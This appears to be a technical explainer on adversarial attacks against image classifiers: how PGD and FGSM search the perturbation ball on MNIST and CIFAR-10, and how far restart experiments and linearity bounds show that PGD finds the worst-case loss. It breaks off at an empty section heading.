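# The adversarial loss landscape on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and how far PGD's local maxima can be trusted

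## Background: the loss an attacker maximises and how PGD climbs it

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person would still recognise it, but a classifier assigns it the wrong class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found such images for every neural network they studied. Random noise is a poor way to make them. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, the classifier was still right about half the time after noise with a standard deviation of 1 was added. Changes optimised against a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, made that network misclassify every image.

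So an attacker has to search for the right change, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). Researchers use PGD to test how robust a network is and to alter training images so that networks trained on them become more robust. Both uses assume that PGD finds a change close to the worst one available. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) give the best-known evidence for this assumption. They ran PGD from many random starting points, and the runs ended at many separate local maxima with nearly equal loss.

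### The images and the allowed changes

Much of the evidence concerns two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9, each 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale. A network receives each image as 784 numbers, which researchers usually rescale from 0–255 to 0–1. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, describes 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Each photograph measures 32 by 32 with three colour values at each position, which makes 3,072 numbers. Below, "pixel" means one of the numbers in an image.

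An attacker with no limit could replace the image with a different one, so the problem needs a budget. The usual rule lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount ε. The images that obey this rule form the perturbation ball around the original. "Ball" is the mathematical term, but the shape is a box because each pixel can vary within its own interval independently of the others. The usual budget is ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10. Some papers write the CIFAR-10 budget as 8, on the scale of 0 to 255.

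The MNIST budget is much larger than the CIFAR-10 budget. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a similar figure, 0.25, and justified it on the grounds that nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or no ink. At ε = 0.3, a blank pixel can rise from 0 to 0.3 and an inked one can fall from 1 to 0.7, which leaves the digit legible. Mądry and colleagues point out that a budget above 0.5 makes no sense, because the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

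### The inner maximisation

Write x for the original image, y for its true class, θ for the network's parameters (the numbers that training sets) and δ for the attacker's change. With S for the set of allowed changes, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Mądry and colleagues call this the inner maximisation because it is nested inside the larger problem of choosing θ. Solving it gives the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss anywhere in the ball.

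L is normally the cross-entropy loss. For each image the network computes ten scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$, one per class, and picks the class with the highest. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability for the true class:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln \sum_{j} e^{z_j}.$$

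Suppose the true class has logit 5 and the nine others have logit 0. The true class has probability 0.94 and the loss is 0.06. If the attacker raises one wrong logit to 5, the true class ties with it, its probability drops to 0.49 and the loss rises to 0.72.

The maximisation is hard because L, as a function of δ, can have many local maxima, points whose loss no nearby allowed point exceeds. Any one of them may be lower than another elsewhere. Trying every possibility is infeasible, since the MNIST box alone has 2^784 corners, around 10^236, and the highest point need not lie at a corner.

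### FGSM and PGD

Both attacks in this part use the gradient, the list of numbers that gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value goes up. Backpropagation, the same procedure that training relies on, computes all 784 or 3,072 of them in one pass. Call them $g_i$. For small changes the loss is close to a straight-line estimate:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

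If one takes the estimate at its word, the best change is easy to find. Each term of the sum is largest when its pixel moves the full distance ε in the direction of the sign of $g_i$. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) this way:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The estimated gain is ε times the sum of all the $|g_i|$, so hundreds of barely visible pixel changes can add up to a large change in the loss. The attacker also has to keep the result within the range of valid pixel values, a step that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

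FGSM finds the true worst case for logistic regression, because that classifier's output depends only on a weighted sum of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On a neural network FGSM is only an approximation, but at the same ε it still made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed MNIST digits. The attack is fast because it needs only one gradient computation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed and should not be expected to give an optimal result.

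The obvious repair is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced this as the "basic iterative method", which starts at the original image. PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, starts at a random point of the ball and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big),$$

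where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point that has left the ball to the nearest point inside it. (Their paper prints the gradient at x. The method needs it at the current point $x^t$, as the formula in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* has it.) "Descent" is a slight misnomer, since the attack climbs the loss; the name fits if one thinks of it as going down the negative of the loss.

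Because the ball is a box, the projection treats each pixel separately and moves any value outside its interval to the nearest end. Here is one step on three MNIST pixels with ε = 0.3. The step size is 0.1, ten times what Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST, to make the movement easy to see. The numbers are made up.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
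| Allowed interval | 0.00 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.65 to 1.00 |
| Current value | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Gradient | −0.40 | 2.10 | 0.03 |
| After the sign step | −0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| After the projection | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Pixel A would have dropped below 0, the minimum pixel value and the value of a blank pixel, so the projection set it back to 0. Pixel B would have exceeded the budget, so the projection set it back to the limit. Pixel C moved the full 0.1 even though its gradient is one-seventieth of B's, because the step uses only the gradient's sign. By the straight-line estimate, this step raises the loss by about 0.13, compared with 0.25 without the projection.

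If the three gradients keep their signs, C reaches 1.00 on the next step. After that, each step leaves the box and the projection returns PGD to the same corner. That corner is a local maximum, since any small allowed move from it goes against the gradient. If a pixel's best value lies in the middle of its interval, the pixel keeps taking full steps of α and moves back and forth across that value without settling on it.

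A PGD run with too few steps can also stop before it reaches a maximum. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2, in units of 1/255, which can move a pixel by at most 14 units. The allowed interval is up to 16 units wide, so a pixel that starts at one end of a full-width interval cannot reach the other. Their hardest test used 20 steps of the same size, which is enough to cross it.

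### What "reliable" can mean

People ask whether PGD is reliable as if this were one question, but there are at least three in it.

One question is whether the point where a PGD run stops is a true local maximum. Pixels that keep hopping between values and runs that are too short both prevent this. The question matters when applying a theorem about local maxima to experimental results, but much less to an attacker, who only needs the image to be misclassified, even if the loss could still rise.

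Another question is whether the endpoint's loss is close to the worst-case loss. An endpoint can be a local maximum with a loss of 0.5 while the loss reaches 6 elsewhere in the ball. Agreement between runs is limited evidence here, because even a thousand runs will agree if they all miss the same narrow peak. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out isolated maxima with much larger loss, and suggest only that gradient methods have trouble finding them.

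To test security, PGD must find a misclassified image whenever the ball contains one. Getting close to the maximum loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. If PGD stops at a loss of 0.95, where the network is still right, and the worst case is 1.05, where it is wrong, PGD has come within 0.1 of the maximum but missed the adversarial example. If PGD stops at a loss of 5, where the network is wrong, and the worst case is 20, it has badly underestimated the worst-case loss but succeeded as an attack.

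### When the loss settles the answer

The last example assumed that a loss of 5 implies an error. With ten classes, two loss thresholds follow from the probabilities adding up to one.

If the network classifies an image correctly, the true class has the largest of the ten probabilities. They add up to one, so the largest is at least 1/10 and the loss is at most ln 10, about 2.303. Any loss above ln 10 therefore guarantees an error. If the loss is below ln 2, about 0.693, the true class has a probability above one half, so no other class can have a higher probability and the classification is correct.

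A loss between 0.693 and 2.303 does not determine whether the network classifies the input correctly. For example, a true-class probability of 0.3 gives a loss of 1.204. The network is right if the remaining 0.7 is spread evenly over the other nine classes, at about 0.08 each, but wrong if it all goes to one class.

The same result comes out of the margin loss m, the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, which is positive exactly when the network gets the image wrong. Rewriting the cross-entropy gives

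$$L = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{z_i - z_y}\Big).$$

The largest of the nine terms in the sum is $e^m$, so the whole sum lies between $e^m$ and $9e^m$, and

$$\ln(1 + e^{m}) \;\le\; L \;\le\; \ln(1 + 9e^{m}).$$

At m = 0, the boundary between right and wrong, the bounds on the cross-entropy are ln 2 and ln 10. The inequality also shows that a given cross-entropy loss determines the margin only to within ln 9, about 2.2 logits. An attack can raise the cross-entropy by raising the logits of several wrong classes without increasing the margin. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that the margin is more directly linked to the decision, since its maximum over the ball is positive whenever an adversarial example exists.

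What we can conclude from the thresholds depends on which loss we compare with them. If the worst-case loss is below ln 2, the ball contains no adversarial example. A loss below ln 2 at PGD's endpoint shows only that the network classifies that point correctly, because the loss could be higher elsewhere in the ball. An average over many images is even less informative. For example, nine images with a loss of 0.1 and one with a loss of 20 average 2.09, which is close to ln 10, although the network classifies nine of the ten correctly.

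### Training, and bounds on robust accuracy

Standard training adjusts θ to lower the average loss on unperturbed training images. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 99.2% of unperturbed test images correctly, but only 6.4% after an FGSM attack with ε = 0.3. Adversarial training first attacks each training image, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The attack is meant to solve the inner maximisation, but the perturbed image it returns may not have the highest possible loss. With PGD as the training attack, the same kind of network classified 98.8% of unperturbed test images correctly, and 95.6% under FGSM.

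A figure like 95.6% is a robust accuracy under a named attack. The exact robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Anyone can check an adversarial example by feeding it to the network, but an attack that finds none may have missed one, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the exact robust accuracy. On that one MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% with 40 PGD steps from a single random start, 91.8% with 100 steps, 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 restarts, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. All four figures are valid upper bounds. The lowest is the most informative, but these measurements don't show how much further a better search would lower it.

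A lower bound on the exact robust accuracy has to be proved, image by image, by a program called a verifier. The verifier tries to show that no point of the ball changes the network's answer, and the share of images for which it succeeds is the lower bound. Zhang (2021), in *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, distinguishes complete verifiers from incomplete ones. Complete verifiers solve the problem exactly, for instance by mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers), and can take hours even on small networks. Incomplete verifiers are faster because they solve an easier problem that bounds the true one, but they leave some safe images unproven.

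Suppose PGD breaks 80 of 1,000 test images, the network gets another 20 wrong without any attack, and a verifier proves 850 safe. The exact robust accuracy then lies between 85% and 90%. For each of the remaining 50 images, either PGD missed an adversarial example or the verifier failed to prove a safe image safe. PGD therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, but its endpoint gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the maximum loss in the ball is at least as high as the loss at any point PGD has reached.

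## What repeated PGD runs show

A single PGD run does not show how far its final loss is below the worst case. Restarting PGD from other points in the ball gives more evidence, because it shows whether other runs reach a much higher loss. Mądry and colleagues did this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, for both standard and adversarially trained networks.

### The restart experiments

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" plots the cross-entropy loss after every step of 20 PGD runs on the same test image, each starting from a point drawn uniformly at random from the perturbation ball. The loss rises in a similar way in all the runs and levels off after a small number of steps. The curves for one image also stay fairly close together, especially on CIFAR-10.

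Twenty runs could easily miss a rare high maximum, so a larger experiment started PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five test images per dataset. Each run continued until the loss stopped rising. The experiment used two networks per dataset, one from standard training and one from adversarial training, for a total of two million runs. For each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow histogram without outliers.

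The final losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks, and the result matters most for these networks. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a smaller network and one with layers ten times as wide. After standard training, 20 steps of PGD left the smaller one correct on 0.8% of test images and the wider one on 3.5%. Finding a higher maximum that PGD had missed would raise the measured worst-case loss of these networks, but it could hardly lower their robust accuracy. After adversarial training, the wider network stayed correct on 45.8% of images under the same attack. Any of those images could have an adversarial example at a higher maximum that PGD missed.

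### How far apart the endpoints are

Mądry and colleagues checked whether the losses for an image agreed simply because all the runs had ended at the same point. They measured the ℓ2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences) and the angle between every pair of endpoints. The distances were close to those expected for two random points in the ball, and the angles were close to 90°.

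The paper gives no figures for the distances, but the expected value is easy to work out if one ignores the limits on pixel values. Each pixel of a random point is uniform on an interval of width 2ε and so has variance ε²/3. The difference between two such pixels has variance 2ε²/3, and over d pixels the typical distance is

$$D \approx \varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2d}{3}}.$$

Two points drawn uniformly at random from the box are typically about 6.9 apart on MNIST and 1.4 apart on CIFAR-10. Opposite corners are 16.8 and 3.5 apart. The limits on pixel values make the typical MNIST distance smaller in practice, because a blank pixel can only get brighter and a fully inked one can only get darker. If every pixel were blank or fully inked, the typical distance would be 3.4.

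Two independent random perturbations would also be nearly orthogonal in so many dimensions. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, so about 95% of such angles fall within 4° of a right angle on MNIST and within 2° on CIFAR-10.

However, the distance between endpoints is weaker evidence of separate maxima than it looks. PGD moves a pixel only if its gradient is not zero, so a pixel that has no effect on the loss stays where the random start put it. This could matter a good deal for the adversarially trained MNIST network. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of the three did little more than cut off pixel values below a threshold. If no allowed change can lift a pixel over the threshold, the filter's output does not depend on that pixel. Two runs could then reach effectively the same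 maximum and still end far apart because their background pixels differ.

Mądry and colleagues found that the loss along the straight line between two endpoints was convex, and lower in the middle than at the ends by a constant factor. It was still considerably higher everywhere on the line than at a random point of the ball. The endpoints must differ in more than pixels that the network ignores, because otherwise the loss would have stayed level along the line.

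A dip on the straight line does not make the two maxima isolated peaks, since a curved path might avoid the dip. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, looked for such paths. They ran PGD twice on the same image, kept two perturbations δ₁ and δ₂ that both fooled the network, and joined them by the curve

$$B(t) = (1-t)^2\,\delta_1 + 2(1-t)t\,\delta_c + t^2\,\delta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

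The control point δ_c starts halfway between δ₁ and δ₂, so the curve begins as a straight line. Gradient steps then move δ_c to raise the average loss along the curve, and a projection keeps the points inside the ball. Kim and colleagues tested intermediate points for 25 CIFAR-10 images, with a limit on each pixel's change, and the network misclassified all of them.

This is compatible with the dip, because Kim and colleagues counted errors rather than comparing losses, and a loss of 10 can fall by half while the network still misclassifies the image. Their result does suggest that successful endpoints often belong to one connected region of adversarial examples, even if they are separate local maxima within it.

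### Perturbations that go against the gradient

FGSM relies on a linear estimate of the loss, in which a perturbation δ changes the loss by $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, the inner product of δ with the gradient at the original image. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that raise the loss even though this sum is negative. Overall, the perturbations also became less correlated with the gradient as the budget grew.

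At these budgets, the gradient at the original image is therefore a poor guide to the loss elsewhere in the ball, which is one reason to start PGD from random points. Mądry and colleagues compared FGSM and PGD on five CIFAR-10 images by plotting the loss along the line from the original image to each attack's result. The loss sometimes rose faster in FGSM's direction near the original image, but PGD's direction always gave the higher loss towards the edge of the ball.

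*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a diagnostic based on the same comparison. It averages, over images, the cosine similarity between the perturbations that FGSM and a 10-step PGD attack return. A value near 1 means that the original gradient already points to where PGD ends up. The paper offers the measure as a possible test for gradient masking, where a network's gradients do not lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results suggest that a large budget alone can lower the similarity, so it makes sense to compare networks only at the same budget. The measure also cannot reveal a maximum that PGD misses, because PGD supplies the reference direction.

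### The first-order conjecture

Based on the narrow histograms, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that any first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the loss and its gradient with respect to the image, "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". If this is right, a network that withstands PGD withstands every first-order attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computation can break it. They regarded first-order attacks as the realistic class here because practically all large-scale optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients.

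The conjecture is weaker than the claim that PGD finds the worst case. It allows for the isolated higher maxima that Mądry and colleagues could not rule out, as long as no gradient method finds them. A complete verifier can find them because it does not have to climb the loss surface, and the adversarial examples it finds are just as real as those found by gradient methods.

The wording also doesn't quantify "significantly better", which refers to the loss, whereas people who test networks mostly care about accuracy. It is unclear whether an attack that follows the gradient of some other function of the logits counts as a competitor.

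Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained networks in several ways to get evidence beyond the histograms. Each percentage is the share of test images that the network still classified correctly.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shortest run | 93.2% (40 steps, 1 start) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, strongest version | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
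| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% (40 steps, 1 start) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| Best attack built on a different network | 95.4% | 64.2% |

No attack did better than the strongest version of PGD, as the conjecture predicts. But the test was fairly easy, because the attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss, a function of the logits, is itself PGD with a different loss, and the attacks built on other networks never used the target's gradients. On MNIST, an attack listed as "targeted", which normally means that it pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class, left 92.7% of images correctly classified with 40 steps and one start. This was slightly fewer than the 93.2% for ordinary PGD with the same steps and starts.

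Accuracy against a weaker first-order attack can be badly misleading. When the wider CIFAR-10 network was trained on FGSM images, it classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but 0.0% of images from 7-step PGD. The conjecture therefore covers only PGD with enough steps and random starts, not every attack that uses gradients.

### Why accuracy falls even though the losses agree

On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the error rate was 6.8% under the shortest PGD run and 10.7% under the strongest version of PGD. Most of the increase came from restarts. With the number of steps fixed at 40, using 20 starts instead of one raised the error rate by 2.8 percentage points. The histograms, by contrast, suggest that one run is about as good as another.

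Both results can be true because accuracy depends on which side of the decision boundary a run ends. If an image has only one plausible wrong class, the network misclassifies it when the loss passes about 0.69. If the final losses for this image range from 0.65 to 0.70, the histogram is very narrow, but some runs find an adversarial example and others don't. If one run in ten finds one, the probability that at least one of 20 runs does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

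The histograms also cover very few images. If the extra errors on MNIST affect 3.9% of test images, five random images have an 82% chance of including none of the affected ones. The experiment could easily have missed images on which the runs reach very different losses.

On CIFAR-10, the main reason is instead that the seven-step runs stopped early. Seven steps are too few to carry a pixel across its full interval, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8% when the number of steps rose to 20. We can learn little about the histograms from runs that stop early, because every run in the histograms continued until the loss levelled off.

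But restarts matter on CIFAR-10 too. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports tests of a network adversarially trained first on other images and then on CIFAR-10. Raising the number of steps to 100, without restarts, lowered its accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach then attacked it with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and accuracy fell to 52.9%. He used only 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The restarts found adversarial examples that most starting points did not lead to, even though adding steps had stopped helping.

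How much restarts help depends on the network. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) compared ordinary PGD with an attack that maximizes several losses in turn, giving both the same number of gradient computations. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, ordinary PGD tended to do better, and the paper concludes that the number of restarts mattered much more there than the choice of loss. On CIFAR-10, the attack with several losses did better. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) found that accuracy kept falling with more restarts. Its version of PGD, which picks starting points that make the network's outputs differ more, needed about 1,000 restarts on MNIST to beat the best earlier attack, but only about 20 on CIFAR-10.

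The effect also appears in newer architectures. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), running PGD from three random starts per image raised its success rate on vision transformers, on both CIFAR-10 and larger datasets. The paper's original figures were averages over several runs. With three starts, an image counts as broken if any run breaks it, so the success rate can exceed such an average only if some runs break images that others don't.

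### What restarts can rule out

Suppose PGD would reach a better maximum from a share q of the points in the ball. These points form the better maxima's basins of attraction. A random start misses these basins with probability 1 − q, and n independent random starts all miss them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) applies the same idea to adversarial examples, equating PGD's success rate from one random start with the share of the ball that lies in their basins.

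If n starts find nothing better, the 95% upper limit on q is the value for which that outcome would have had a probability of 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The limit is about 0.003% with 100,000 starts, but 14% with 20 starts, a common number for testing a network. So if 20 restarts all fail to fool the network on an image, the basins of better maxima could still fill an eighth of the ball.

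A limit of 3 in 100,000 on a basin's share of the volume restricts its width very little in 784 dimensions. A box inside the MNIST ball with sides 98.7% as long as the ball's has 0.987⁷⁸⁴ of its volume, or about 3 in 100,000. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions, the sides can be 99.7% as long for about the same share. A basin can thus span almost the full range of every pixel and still be so small in volume that 100,000 random starts would probably miss it.

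The limit applies only to one image, one network and one version of PGD, since changing the step size changes the basins. It does not bound the height of a missed maximum. Even if the five images had been drawn at random from the test set and all had shown the same pattern, the same calculation with n = 5 would allow up to 45% of test images to behave differently.

### A function on which the runs agree and are all wrong

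An invented example shows how far the evidence from restarts can mislead. It does not come from any experiment or any trained network. Let 784 coordinates each range from −1 to 1, and let the "loss" be the sum over all of them of

$$f(t) = \max\big(t,\; 5(-t-0.7)\big).$$

For a single coordinate, f has a maximum of 1 at t = 1 and a higher maximum of 1.5 at t = −1, with a minimum between them at t ≈ −0.58. Ascent in small steps moves a coordinate to 1 if it starts to the right of this minimum and to −1 if it starts to the left. A random start lies to the left with probability 0.208.

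Since each coordinate can end at either maximum, the sum has 2⁷⁸⁴ local maxima, one at each corner. The highest has every coordinate at −1 and a value of 784 × 1.5 = 1,176. Runs reach 784 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.208), or about 866, on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.

| Point | Value of the sum |
|---|---|
| Random point, on average | 204 |
| Halfway between two endpoints, on average | 542 |
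| FGSM from the centre | 784 |
| Endpoint of a random run | 866 ± 6 |
| Best of 100,000 random runs | about 890 |
| Global maximum | 1,176 |

Nearly everything that Mądry and colleagues observed happens here too. The runs end at different maxima with almost the same value, and 100,000 restarts produce no outliers. Two endpoints are typically 32 apart, compared with 23 for two random points. The sum is convex along any straight line, so it dips between two endpoints, but it stays well above the value at a random point. The highest corner lies directly opposite the gradient at the centre. One difference is that the angle between two endpoints, seen from the centre, is about 70° instead of 90°.

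Yet every run ends about a quarter below the global maximum. The runs end at similar values because each value is a sum over many independent coordinates, so the variations average out. In any run, about a fifth of the coordinates end at the better maximum. A run reaches the global maximum from a random start only if all 784 coordinates start to the left of the valley, which has a probability of about 1 in 10⁵³⁴. A run that starts at the corner where every coordinate is −1 is already at the global maximum. The conjecture about first-order attacks therefore fails for this function too, because a gradient attack from a better starting point beats PGD from random ones.

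The example shows that the reported observations, taken together, are compatible with a large gap. It does not show that PGD falls a quarter short on MNIST, because the loss of a real network is not a sum of separate functions of each pixel. Measuring the actual gap requires an independent way to find the worst case, such as the exact solvers that a later section covers.

### Later studies of where PGD goes

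Independent repetitions of the 100,000-restart histograms on MNIST or CIFAR-10 are hard to find, though restart histograms exist for networks trained with logit pairing, a defence discussed later. Other work has looked more closely at the path of a single run and its endpoint.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) studied PGD on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. It compared three copies of a small convolutional network, one with standard training and two adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. For each network, Durgule recorded one 20-step run from a random start on each of 3,000 correctly classified images. The loss rose and then levelled off before the last step, as it had on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With only one run per image, the study cannot show whether different runs agree.

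Durgule also argues that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, but his comparison does not support this because it uses losses from attacks at ε = 0.1 and accuracies from attacks at ε = 0.2. The two adversarially trained networks had nearly the same average final loss at ε = 0.1, 0.388 and 0.440, and robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24% at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 their robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar losses went with similar robustness.

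His results show that a low average loss can hide misclassified images. Both averages are well below ln 2, yet at ε = 0.1, PGD with three restarts made the first network misclassify about 15% of the images it had originally classified correctly, and the second about 11%. The study covers one dataset and one small architecture, and its author, an independent researcher, notes that stronger attacks remain to be tried.

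Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, asked what the loss surface looks like where PGD ends. They did not measure flatness by changing the image. Their "relative sharpness" describes how strongly the loss curves when the weights of the last layer change:

$$\kappa = \lVert w\rVert^2 \;\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\; \sum_i \phi_i^2,$$

where w stands for those weights, p_j for the probability of class j and φ for the features that the layer receives. The middle factor depends only on the network's confidence. It is 0.5 when two classes tie at one half each, and about 0.002 when one class has a probability of 0.999 and another has the rest.

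When κ was computed after each of 10 PGD steps at ε = 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 network from standard training, it rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high. This follows from the formula for κ, which gives a large value near the boundary between two classes, where the network is unsure. Past the boundary, the network soon becomes confident in the wrong class, and κ shrinks.

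Walter and colleagues describe these regions as flat valleys in which gradients nearly vanish, but κ measures curvature, so a low κ does not imply a small slope. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the true-class logit is p_y − 1. When the network is confidently wrong, p_y is close to 0, so the derivative is close to −1, its most extreme value. The loss is then almost linear in the logits, with little curvature but a steep slope. If PGD levels off there, the more likely reason is that the pixels have reached the limits of the ball or are oscillating around their best values. A low κ at the endpoint therefore does not show that PGD has reached the highest loss in the ball.

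Confidence in the correct class has the opposite effect, because p_y − 1 is then close to zero. Walter and colleagues demonstrated this by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor s, which makes the network more confident but leaves its decisions essentially unchanged. PGD reduced accuracy to 0% at s = 1 but left it at 93% at s = 100, as high as without any attack. Adversarial examples from the unscaled network still fooled the scaled ones every time, so scaling had not removed them.

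When p_y is close enough to 1, a computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero and PGD stays at its starting point. Restarts may not reveal the problem, because if the network is that confident throughout most of the ball, nearly all runs will end at a loss close to zero, and their histogram will be as narrow as any that Mądry and colleagues published.

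## What theory says about when PGD comes close to the worst case

PGD runs can reach similar losses and still all fall far below the worst case, so a guarantee has to come from the shape of the loss inside the ball. A single gradient step comes close to the worst case if the loss is nearly linear there, but for arbitrary networks, finding the worst case is computationally intractable. Trained networks lie between these extremes, and the theorems that come closest to describing them rely on strong assumptions.

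### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier with two classes, such as logistic regression, FGSM finds the exact worst case, x + ε·sign(w), where w is the wrong class's weights minus the true class's. PGD reaches the same point because the gradient's signs never change, so each pixel moves in one direction until it hits its limit.

With three classes, PGD can miss the worst case even on a linear classifier. In an invented example, the attacker controls one number δ between −1 and 1, and the two wrong logits minus the true logit are 3δ − 4 and −5δ − 4. The loss is 0.04 at δ = 0. It rises to 0.31 at δ = 1, where the classifier is still right, and to 1.31 at δ = −1, where it is wrong. The loss is lowest at δ ≈ 0.06, so about 47% of random starts climb to δ = 1 and miss the error at δ = −1.

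The attacker can avoid this by treating each wrong class separately. The difference between one wrong logit and the true logit is linear, so one step maximises it, and the largest of these maxima is the exact worst-case margin.

### The 2γ bound

The loss of a neural network is not linear, but it may be close to linear within the ball. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how close by the largest error of the straight-line estimate. With g for the gradient at the original image,

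$$\gamma = \max_{\delta \in S}\,\big|\,L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g\cdot\delta\,\big|.$$

They use γ to bound how much any allowed change can raise the loss. It also bounds how far FGSM falls short. Let δ* be the worst allowed change and δ_F the FGSM change, which maximises g·δ over the ball. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
L(x+\delta^*) &\le L(x) + g\cdot\delta^* + \gamma \\
&\le L(x) + g\cdot\delta_F + \gamma \\
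&\le L(x+\delta_F) + 2\gamma.
\end{aligned}$$

The first and third lines follow from the definition of γ, and the second holds because no allowed change has a larger inner product with g than δ_F. So the loss at the FGSM point is within 2γ of the worst case.

The bound does not carry over to PGD automatically. For example, the function 2 + t + 0.1·cos(100t), for t between −1 and 1, stays within 0.2 of its tangent line at t = 0, and FGSM from t = 0 reaches the global maximum of 3.09 at t = 1. But the function has small peaks about 0.06 apart. If PGD starts at −0.5 and takes steps much shorter than that spacing, it stops at the nearest peak, where the value is 1.60. Running FGSM as well and keeping the better of the two results restores the 2γ guarantee.

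A harder problem is that γ is a maximum over the ball of a function no more concave than the loss, so a search for γ can only give a lower bound on it. If the loss has a narrow peak that PGD misses, the straight-line estimate is badly wrong at that peak, and a gradient search for γ may well miss it too. Doubling the measured value therefore gives only an estimate of FGSM's shortfall, not a guaranteed bound.

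For a smooth network, an upper limit on curvature would avoid the search. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. If none of its eigenvalues exceeds M in absolute value anywhere in the ball, then

$$\gamma \le \tfrac{1}{2} M \max_{\delta \in S} \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2} M d\,\varepsilon^2,$$

where d is the number of pixels. This gives γ ≤ 1.5M on CIFAR-10 and γ ≤ 35M on MNIST at the usual budgets. To guarantee γ ≤ 0.1, M would have to be below 0.066 on CIFAR-10 and below 0.003 on MNIST. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows how to compute an upper limit on a network's curvature from its layers, without searching the ball. In networks whose layers never magnify a difference between two inputs, the limit is simply a sum of one term per layer. Most networks in the PGD literature do not have this property.

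### How linear the loss is on CIFAR-10

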